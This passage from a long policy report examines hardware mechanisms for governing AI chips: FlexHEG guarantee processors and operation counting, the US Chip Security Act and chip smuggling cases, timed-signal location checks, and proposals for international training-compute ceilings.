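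All this depends on the guarantee processor being able to monitor what the chip actually does. In the strongest design, it controls an interlock, a gate on the only path for data and instructions into the chip. The interlock can treat the chip as a black box, so the design can work with chips from different makers. It also encrypts all data leaving the case, so that spies can't read it and guarantee processors can recognise messages from one another.

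The gate has to keep up with the traffic, and there is far more traffic close to the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much extra computing it would take to encrypt the data of an H100 at three points:

| Where the gate is | Data passing through it | Encryption work, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | About 11% |
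| On the fast links to neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes a second | About 3% |
| On the route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | About 0.5% |

They favour the route to the network, where a replaceable part called the network interface controller already handles the traffic and often encrypts it. But much of the data that neighbouring chips send each other never reaches this controller. To monitor that data, the guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory, and a skilled opponent might be able to falsify what it reads.

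### The sealed case

An owner who could open the case could disconnect the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident case is enough if inspectors will check it. A tamper-responsive case automatically wipes the secret keys when sensors, such as a fine wire mesh in its walls, detect a break. A battery keeps the sensors working while the power is off. The case can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses or burning the chip's surface with a reactive material.

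A case that can destroy a $30,000 chip sounds like the kill switch that Nvidia warned about. To address this, the designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor and from any network, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A false alarm would still ruin a working chip. Petrie and Aarne aim to make false alarms rare but cannot say how rare they would be.

Heat and repairs also make sealing difficult. A B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the case must let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. Sealing a whole rack would be simpler, but racks need maintenance. If one chip in 100 failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about an even chance of at least one failure in its first year. The operator would then have to break the seal or carry on without the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start.

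### Changing the rules

The "flexible" in the name refers to the rules, which are software. A guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough parties on a fixed list had signed it, so the manufacturer could not change the rules alone. This resembles the shared start switch that Sastry and colleagues described, except that the parties would approve a rule once and the processors would then apply it to every later job without further approval.

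Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for bigger changes. If seven states can sign updates, four signatures might be enough to move a limit within an agreed range, while a whole new set of rules might need six. The most dangerous updates are probably those that change the list of signatories. If five of the seven signatures were enough for that, five states could expel the other two and then set the rules for the expelled states' chips.

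An owner who dislikes a new rule could decline to install it. This hardly matters if the processors only report on what a chip has done, because each report identifies the rules it refers to. To enforce a rule on everyone, the designers would combine FlexHEG with expiring licences, each specifying the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a change for up to three months.

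### Built in, added on or installed as firmware

Manufacturers and data-centre operators could introduce FlexHEG in several ways, and the safest is the slowest.

| Version | What changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the chip or its circuit board | Hardest to remove or deceive | Needs the manufacturer's help and leaves out existing chips |
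| Retrofitted | The operator swaps a part such as the network controller and seals the machine | Covers existing chips of several makes | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Firmware | The manufacturer signs new firmware for processors already in the machine | Needs no new parts | Relies on the chip's existing protection, and outsiders can't easily audit it |

For the integrated version, Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Old chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for leading models, based on Epoch AI's figures for how fast Nvidia's installed computing power grows. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between late 2030 and late 2034.

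A retrofit or a firmware update might take two to four years if everything fits together easily. Amazon already puts its own network controllers into some Nvidia racks, so the controller can be replaced in practice. But large cloud companies have built their networks around their own controllers, and making them change would be expensive. Ordinary software that keeps signed records of what a chip has run could be ready even sooner, but it could not stop an owner from running something else.

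### A limit on operations, step by step

Suppose that seven states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations in one training run. Whatever the merits of such a limit as a rule, it is among the easiest for a guarantee processor to enforce, because it requires only counting. Petrie and Aarne describe how the processors could do it together:

1. Enough of the states sign the new limit, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs it.
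2. The developer turns the chips off and on again, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. While a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations, using the chip's own counters, the instructions it receives or its power consumption.
4. When a chip sends a result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the result and how many operations each has done.
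5. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
6. When the counts in a log add up to 10^26, the guarantee processor stops its chip.

The log has to list the chips separately because results go back and forth. Say chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back:

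| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs end with the right total of 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

The method also works for a large cluster. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach the limit when each had done about 10^21 operations. A log with 100,000 entries of about 28 bytes each takes up 2.8 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. The logs are always slightly out of date, because a chip can add the others' work to its log only when their results arrive. If the chips swap results every 10 seconds, the cluster could overshoot by about 4×10^20 operations, or 0.0004%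 of the limit.

Restarting is a more serious problem. A developer could stop just before the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a new run as if it were ordinary data, with all the counts back at zero. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would have to restrict large amounts of outside data. They could accept only data that an auditor had examined, which they would recognise by a digital fingerprint, or data that had existed for at least three months. A developer who wanted 10^27 operations would then need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, or 27 months in total waiting time. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) This would slow a determined developer but not stop one, and it would also delay honest developers who use new data that no auditor has examined.

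### What outsiders learn

At the end of a training run, the guarantee processors can combine their logs into what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls a receipt. A detailed receipt might list how many operations each chip performed. The processors can shorten it to a single signed statement that training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. A foreign government that receives this statement learns that the developer kept to the limit, but not the exact count, the model's design, the training data or the code. In most versions, the owner decides whether to send the receipt, although a law could require it.

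Proving that something did not happen takes more information. To show that it trained no model above the limit, a developer has to account for all its chips at all times, with receipts that add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Undeclared chips would not appear in the total.

The August 2024 memo promised even more privacy. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* says that chip registries, location tracking and human inspections would be unnecessary because each chip would check itself. Under Dalrymple's original idea, the authorities would not even know who owned each chip. That would require nearly perfect software and a nearly unbreakable case. In *flexHEG*, a talk he gave as Davidad, the nickname he generally uses, Dalrymple cited a US military research project from the 2010s as proof that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs.

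By April 2025 he and his co-authors had concluded that the original version was probably infeasible, at least at first. In an appendix to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they write that nobody could justify so much trust in an untried device, so inspectors would have to visit and would need a list of who has the chips and where. This large concession brings back the registry and the inspections that FlexHEG was supposed to replace. It also brings the proposal closer to Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he compared AI hardware to uranium.

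FlexHEG could in principle enforce many rules besides an operations limit. The memo's examples include caps on training data and mandatory safety tests during training. A guarantee processor could also encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. This would address a weakness of most compute rules, which stop working once somebody copies the model.

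A guarantee processor cannot enforce rules that depend on the user's intent. For example, a program that searches for security holes does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. Like Russell's proof-checking chip, the processor also cannot enforce a rule that a model be "safe" until somebody defines the word exactly.

### Prototypes: the plan and the result

According to the memo, a concentrated effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The memo uses technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 on which level 2 is roughly a worked-out idea and level 7 is a prototype that works in real conditions. It rates the components at levels 2 to 6 and sets a target of level 7 or above for all of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) asked teams applying for the grants to reach levels 6 to 7 within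 12 months.

According to the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a team demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption in detail, which would help with counting operations but can't enforce anything by itself. The undated blog post adds that no FlexHEG projects were active when it appeared, though some of the funded companies may have continued working on individual parts.

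In April 2026 Ansari still put FlexHEG at levels 2 to 3, which cover ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. No complete FlexHEG device appears to exist in December 2026, so the memo's target was missed by a wide margin. Petrie and Aarne also wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building now, but that looks unachievable.

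Part of the explanation is money. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, so the 2024 grants covered less than half of the lowest figure. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, a much heavier load for a few start-ups and university groups than for a chip company. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million, but for hardware controls of all kinds. The larger obstacle is probably that Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, doesn't want the product. Third parties can design a guarantee processor, but they would need Nvidia to build it into its chips.

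### How ready the alternatives are

Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, rated FlexHEG as one of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Seven of them monitor what chips do, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The ratings have four grades:

| Rating | Readiness levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Inspecting data centres, metering their electricity, closing a cloud account |
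| Near-term | 4–6 | A chip registry, checking a chip's location by timing its replies |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG reports, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Shared control over starting a training run, networking limits inside the chip |

The main finding is that the mechanisms that would most benefit states in a treaty with a rival, counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, are among the least mature. These states would benefit most because they have less access and less trust than a government that regulates companies on its own territory. Such a government can demand records, send inspectors and punish liars, so it can manage with the mechanisms in the top half of the table.

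Ansari adds that time may be short. CNAS estimates that development would take one and a half to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Chip manufacturing would have to stay concentrated enough during that time for a few governments to require the feature, which is far from certain now that Chinese firms supply so much of their home market.

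The ratings may be slightly pessimistic, because Ansari relied on published work and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. A company or a defence laboratory could be further along than the table shows. A treaty also does not have to wait for FlexHEG, since inspectors, seals and cameras are available now and the FlexHEG designers would start with them. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic rules, where owners mostly cooperate, and saving sealed guarantee processors for agreements between states.

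### Cost and older chips

Nobody has published a measured cost for FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if national leaders supported it. For the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, which cost $300 million, those percentages come to $3–6 million, $15 million and $60 million. An extra $60 million would be a heavy cost for a company, but not for a government that feared a catastrophe.

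Like Russell's checker, FlexHEG would not cover older chips, and its designers accept that it could govern only the largest projects. This matters less for a limit of 10^26 operations than for most rules, because a group with a few hundred old chips would need decades to reach that limit.

### Tampering by states

A state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own laboratories. Petrie and Aarne found only four products on the market with the highest rating under the American standard for tamper protection, all small security devices that produce far less heat than an AI chip. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best protective cases available today. They can't estimate the cost per chip.

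That cost may matter more than whether an attack is possible, since a leading training run needs tens of thousands of chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants only to make attacks too expensive to repeat on that scale. Ansari agrees that even a state could hardly take thousands of chips apart one by one. He thinks a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is the greater danger, because it would be in every chip. Defending against that means watching the factories, which requires the cooperation of the countries they are in.

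Ansari concludes that protection need not be perfect. As with the IAEA's seals, it would be enough if cheating left evidence that inspectors could find. This works only if the other states find out in time to respond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reports a simple model in which an agreement is stable if a cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance, if the race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero and the agreement counts as 1, the numbers roughly balance:

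- cheating with quick detection: 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01
- cheating with slow detection and a 95% chance of winning: 0.9 × 0.95 × 1.5 ≈ 1.28

The inputs are guesses about what leaders believe, so the model can't show that a real treaty would hold. It suggests that a seal is of little use if nobody inspects it for six months, and that a case that immediately disables the chip when tampered with would be much more useful to a nervous rival.

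### Who would control the rules

A chip's owner could set the rules alone and use the guarantee processor only to prove things to customers. Alternatively, one government could set the rules for every chip it exports, or several governments could set them together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* admits that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main safeguard is to require the approval of several major states, so that no state could use the rules for its own political ends. This protects the major states from each other, but it does much less for a small country whose approval isn't required, or for citizens if all the governments want the same thing, such as chips that report on dissidents.

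Dalrymple originally wanted the hardware to rule this out by permanently limiting what any future rule could require. He and his co-authors now doubt that early versions could do this. Somebody would have to define terms such as "backdoor" exactly, in firmware that nobody could later correct. They also see no guarantee that the governments with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

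They think devices that only verify, with no forced updates, would best keep the spirit of the original plan. States would gain no new power to switch off anyone's computers, which would make the system easier to accept. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. But a state could leave such an agreement at any time and keep using its chips, and the other states would know only that it had left.

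Enforced rules would make the agreement harder to leave, though more so for some countries than others. A country that imports its chips would be bound by the rules for as long as it used those chips, but one with its own advanced factories could start making chips without guarantee processors and would be free of the rules once it had enough of these new chips.

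## The Chip Security Act and checks on where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require advanced AI chips sold abroad to come with some way of checking that nobody has illegally moved them to China or another forbidden country. Ordinary software or a visit from an inspector could be enough. Unlike FlexHEG, the Act does not depend on a device that nobody has finished or on an agreement between rival governments. As of December 2026, it is part of the annual defence bill, so it is probably closer to becoming law than any of the chip controls that researchers have proposed.

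### Export controls and smuggling

The United States imposed broad restrictions on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. According to CNAS, a year later it began requiring licences for exports to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on, and in 2024 it widened the controls again. The United States allows some sales of H200 chips to China, but this exception does not cover Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

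Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, but a smuggler can set up a new company within days for a few thousand dollars, and officials may need years to expose it. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

American prosecutors have brought several large cases. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with allegedly sending about 400 A100 chips to China through a Florida company whose name suggested it was an estate agency. The next month it announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same investigation had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.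 In March 2026 a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). According to New Kerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*, the chips in the recent cases were worth billions of dollars.

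Nobody knows the total, and Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 has a very wide range. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports. By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies own the equivalent of roughly 1 million H100s, not counting smuggled chips. If the smuggled chips were about as fast as H100s, one year's smuggling would compare with that stock as follows:

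- lowest estimate: 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1%
- central estimate: 140,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 14%

Nvidia's description fits the first figure but not the second.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. A freight company can still move a system that heavy. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, contrasts Huang's denial with his admission to the Senate in December 2026 that smuggling was happening.

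Caro also shows that investigators can't rely on billing addresses to find chips. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is a normal business practice and not evidence of smuggling.

### The bill's path through Congress

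Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and six other members from both parties. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, names the Republican Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor of the Senate version. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking part.

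As the bill advanced, its requirements became more flexible and its deadline longer. The original would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks, according to Legis1. A July 2025 rewrite, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025), allowed inspections or a company's certification as alternatives to electronic checks. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026 set a deadline of one year. Legis1 gives the committee's vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, which produces no count.

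Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of other measures often try to attach them to it. Huizenga offered the chip bill as an amendment to the House's defence bill in June. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported the same month that the Senate's version would probably include the chip bill and two related ones. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed.

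A senior House Republican released the negotiated defence bill, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, report Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the three chip measures by name:

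- The Chip Security Act covers the tracking of chips.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for a final vote. It would then need the president's signature.

### What the June amendment would require

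Huizenga's June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), sets out the scheme in detail, though negotiators may have changed parts of it since. It covers data-centre AI chips and computers that contain them, but not gaming cards, ordinary processors or any chip inside the United States. It exempts companies that manufacture chips without designing them, so TSMC would have no duties under it.

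The Commerce Department would first study which checks work and what they cost. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, the department would have to report to Congress by 18 July 2027, propose rules by 16 September and issue final rules by 20 December. From then on, every covered chip exported or resold abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had illegally diverted it. The department could set stricter requirements for some regions or buyers than for others.

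The act would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user abroad and to make companies supply the information. Such a record would be close to the registry that Sastry and colleagues described. The final rules "may" also oblige companies to tell the department when a check fails, but the act does not require this, so under weak rules a company could know that chips are missing while the government does not.

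Under a separate clause, nothing in the text directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or new hardware for location checks. The clause does not fully ban such requirements, because the department keeps any other powers it has under export law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft with firmer wording, which would have prohibited features that disable a chip without due process.

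The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security, and left out more comparable foreign chips than its other powers could handle. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver. The department would also consider whether chips with good location checks could go to more countries, much as CNAS and rebuilding.tech have suggested.

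The June text has two large gaps. First, the duty applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so chips already in foreign data centres could go unchecked as long as nobody legally moved or sold them. Second, the duty does not apply to chips sold inside the United States, where the companies in the Florida and Texas cases were based. A smuggler who buys chips there and ships them out secretly will not install a tracking mechanism first. Nvidia could close much of the second gap by putting the same software into every chip it sells.

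### Inspections and company statements

The June text lists three kinds of check and lets the department approve others.

| Check | Who provides the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An auditor who visits the data centre | Slow, and the owner may prepare for it |
| Company attestation | The company that controls the chips | Relies on the company's honesty and records |
| Timed signal | The chip and a server at a known location | A slow reply or no reply proves little |

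An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a buyer should have 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 100. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30). The inspector should also have each chip sign a random number, because a smuggler can move a label from one chip to another.

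The Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026) criticises this wording in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because owners who know the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The Malaysian smuggler with 2,400 chips relied on knowing when inspectors might come, since the chips had to be in the data centre only then. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rules.

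A company attestation is a business's statement that it can account for all its chips. It is different from the attestation that a device signs. The company would normally have to be American or an American company's subsidiary, and it would have to show that it securely controls the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft or Google could easily give such a statement for a data centre it runs in Malaysia. Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, could give one only if the department had decided it was reliable.

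### Timing a chip's reply

The third method uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted operator sets up a "landmark" server at a known place. As in attestation, the server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server also measures how long the exchange takes.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel in each direction:

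- 2 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 400 km

The chip is therefore within about 400 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because bends in the cables, network equipment and the signing itself all add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. A dishonest owner can add delay but can't reduce the time light takes to make the journey.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in southern Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is over 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A reply after 4 milliseconds rules out Hainan, which is why a fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is. A reply after 25 milliseconds could come from Hainan or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested connection, so it is only a reason to measure again or send an inspector.

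The example assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. A radio link carries signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would conclude from a 4-millisecond reply only that the chip is within 600 km, which still rules out Hainan. Places near the Chinese border need more precise timing. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip in China, even assuming ordinary fibre.

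Someone who smuggled a chip to Shanghai could leave a computer in Malaysia to answer location checks in its place. If that computer only forwarded the messages to the chip, the round trip to Shanghai would measurably delay the replies. A plain chip licence lacks this safeguard, because an owner can forward it without anyone noticing. The smuggler could still pass the checks by extracting the chip's secret key and copying it to the computer in Malaysia, so the method is only as secure as the chip's protection against physical attack.

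A smuggler can more easily keep the chip off the internet. The server then gets no reply, and the chip keeps working because the June text doesn't provide for a kill switch. Investigators would learn which serial number had stopped replying and who last owned the chip. But they would have to rule out innocent explanations, because a chip also stops replying when it breaks or when its owner isolates a sensitive system from the network.

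### CSET's study of location checks

The most detailed assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared ways of locating chips by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and considered timed signals and physical inspections the most feasible. Timed signals also did better than other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections and inspections in which owners send their chips to an examiner.

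The study recommends a central system of timed signals, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Inspections cost more in the long run because each additional data centre needs more visits, while one set of servers can check a growing number of chips. The study calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

It concludes that location checks would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that they have "significant shortcomings" that, in the researchers' view, have received too little attention. This seems right, given how easily a smuggler can disconnect a chip. The checks may be most useful for helping the US export control agency, which has a handful of officers in Asia, decide which data centres to visit first.

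CSET would let each company choose its own method during a trial period, after which the government could require the best ones. The June text is compatible with this. CSET also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and to report any chip that is somewhere else. Otherwise each owner could assume that the next one was responsible. The body could be the Commerce Department's export bureau, the chip designers or an independent organisation. An outside organisation certified by the bureau would run the servers, so that a company such as Nvidia would not be judging its own customers.

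### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. Bot Mutiny, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed at the time that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. But Nvidia would not say whether the software could help prevent smuggling, and it avoided the question again in October 2026.

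Six weeks later, Huang told the Senate in his written statement that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia had previously described the software's purpose differently, though the software may also have changed in the meantime.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers install themselves. The requirement Nvidia announced in November 2026 covers specialist AI cloud companies abroad, such as Megaspeed. It apparently does not cover a foreign telephone company, a university or a trading company that buys servers, since Huang's statement did not extend it to them.

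Even a compulsory programme run by Nvidia would differ from the one CSET recommends, because Nvidia would choose which customers to check and what to do about a missing chip, and could change either policy at any time. A law would also bind AMD, and would give the government grounds to penalise a company that ignored the results.

### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster said that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

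Foster's account deserves some caution because he is one of the bill's main sponsors and said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the story. But other evidence supports him on one point, that the technology can work. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the means of tracking chips were readily available. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

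The association and Foster could both be right. A laboratory prototype shows that a chip can answer a timed signal, but not that millions of chips in dozens of countries can do so reliably and without creating a weakness for hackers or breaking local privacy laws. The June text takes some of these problems into account by requiring public consultation and special provisions for countries with strict data laws.

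Trade associations have gone further and asked for proof at "global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it worldwide. A large trial, perhaps with every new chip sold to Malaysia and Singapore, would be a sensible compromise. The department could arrange one under the June text, which allows requirements to vary by region.

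Some of the bill's supporters also have money at stake. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill in June 2026. These companies know the technology well, but their endorsement is no more disinterested than Nvidia's reluctance, because chipmakers and their customers will probably need services like theirs if the bill passes.

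Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect. The Chip Security Act left out this part of his 2025 plan. Location checks would help the issuer decide whether to renew a licence, but requiring licences would also bring back the objections to kill switches that the June text was meant to avoid.

### Where a chip is and what it computes

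A location check can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips there will respond to the landmark server quickly and pass the check. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to study ways of detecting whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip as well as diverted it, but its actual requirement covers only diversion. The December defence bill deals with rentals. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would make the department require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

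A chip's location also does not show what it is computing. When Sugon built the surveillance centre in Urumqi, American law did not yet restrict sales to the company. A timed signal would have confirmed that the chips were in Xinjiang, where their buyer had said they would be, but not that they were being used to search for faces. CNAS considers this limit a benefit, because an honest owner can show that a chip is in a permitted country without disclosing its exact address or what it is computing.

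## International limits on the computing used to train AI

Some researchers want states to agree on a training-compute ceiling, a limit on the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. They think nobody should build certain models, even with chips that honest owners hold in permitted countries. FlexHEG could enforce a ceiling inside the chip, but inspectors could also check compliance from outside with existing methods. Deciding where to set the limit is harder, as is judging whether the number of operations will still indicate how dangerous a model is once developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations.

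### Four proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known call for a limit in TIME magazine. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), he asked states to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips, and to stop all large training runs. Any remaining training would be subject to a ceiling on computing power, which would fall over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quotes his demand that the moratorium be "indefinite and worldwide".

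Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a similar moratorium as a draft treaty, which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The moratorium would last until experts and policymakers were confident that more powerful systems could be safe.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while allowing less powerful systems. In *Chapter 8* of a book-length essay, Aguirre (2025) separates what states should prohibit from what they should only manage. He argues that prohibitions have to be international because a developer can get around a national one by moving. His plan would cap training at 10^27 operations and the running of a model at 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 250,000 H100 chips deliver in practice.

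MIRI's own plan is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they reported them first and accepted monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

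The fourth proposal is the "Pause Button" paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI. The paper gives 10^25 operations only as an example of an initial ceiling, and focuses more on how regulators would set, enforce and check a limit.

| Proposal | Limit on one training run | Who checks | What follows a breach |
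|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No large runs, and a falling ceiling on the rest | Intelligence services, helped by records of GPU sales | In the last resort, an airstrike on the data centre |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | Governments, partly through controls in the chips | Chips stop when their permission runs out |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | An international technical body and the member states | Sanctions first, with force as a last resort |
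| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations, as an example | Auditors who inspect supply chains and logs of chip use | Fines and seizure of chips |

The highest proposed limit, 10^27 operations, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24. Ten thousand H100s would reach the lowest in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Aguirre set his cap above the computing used to train the models of early 2025, so the industry could have continued most of its work. Scher and colleagues set theirs below the computing used to train models that people were already using. Their proposal would let people keep using existing, safe applications, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

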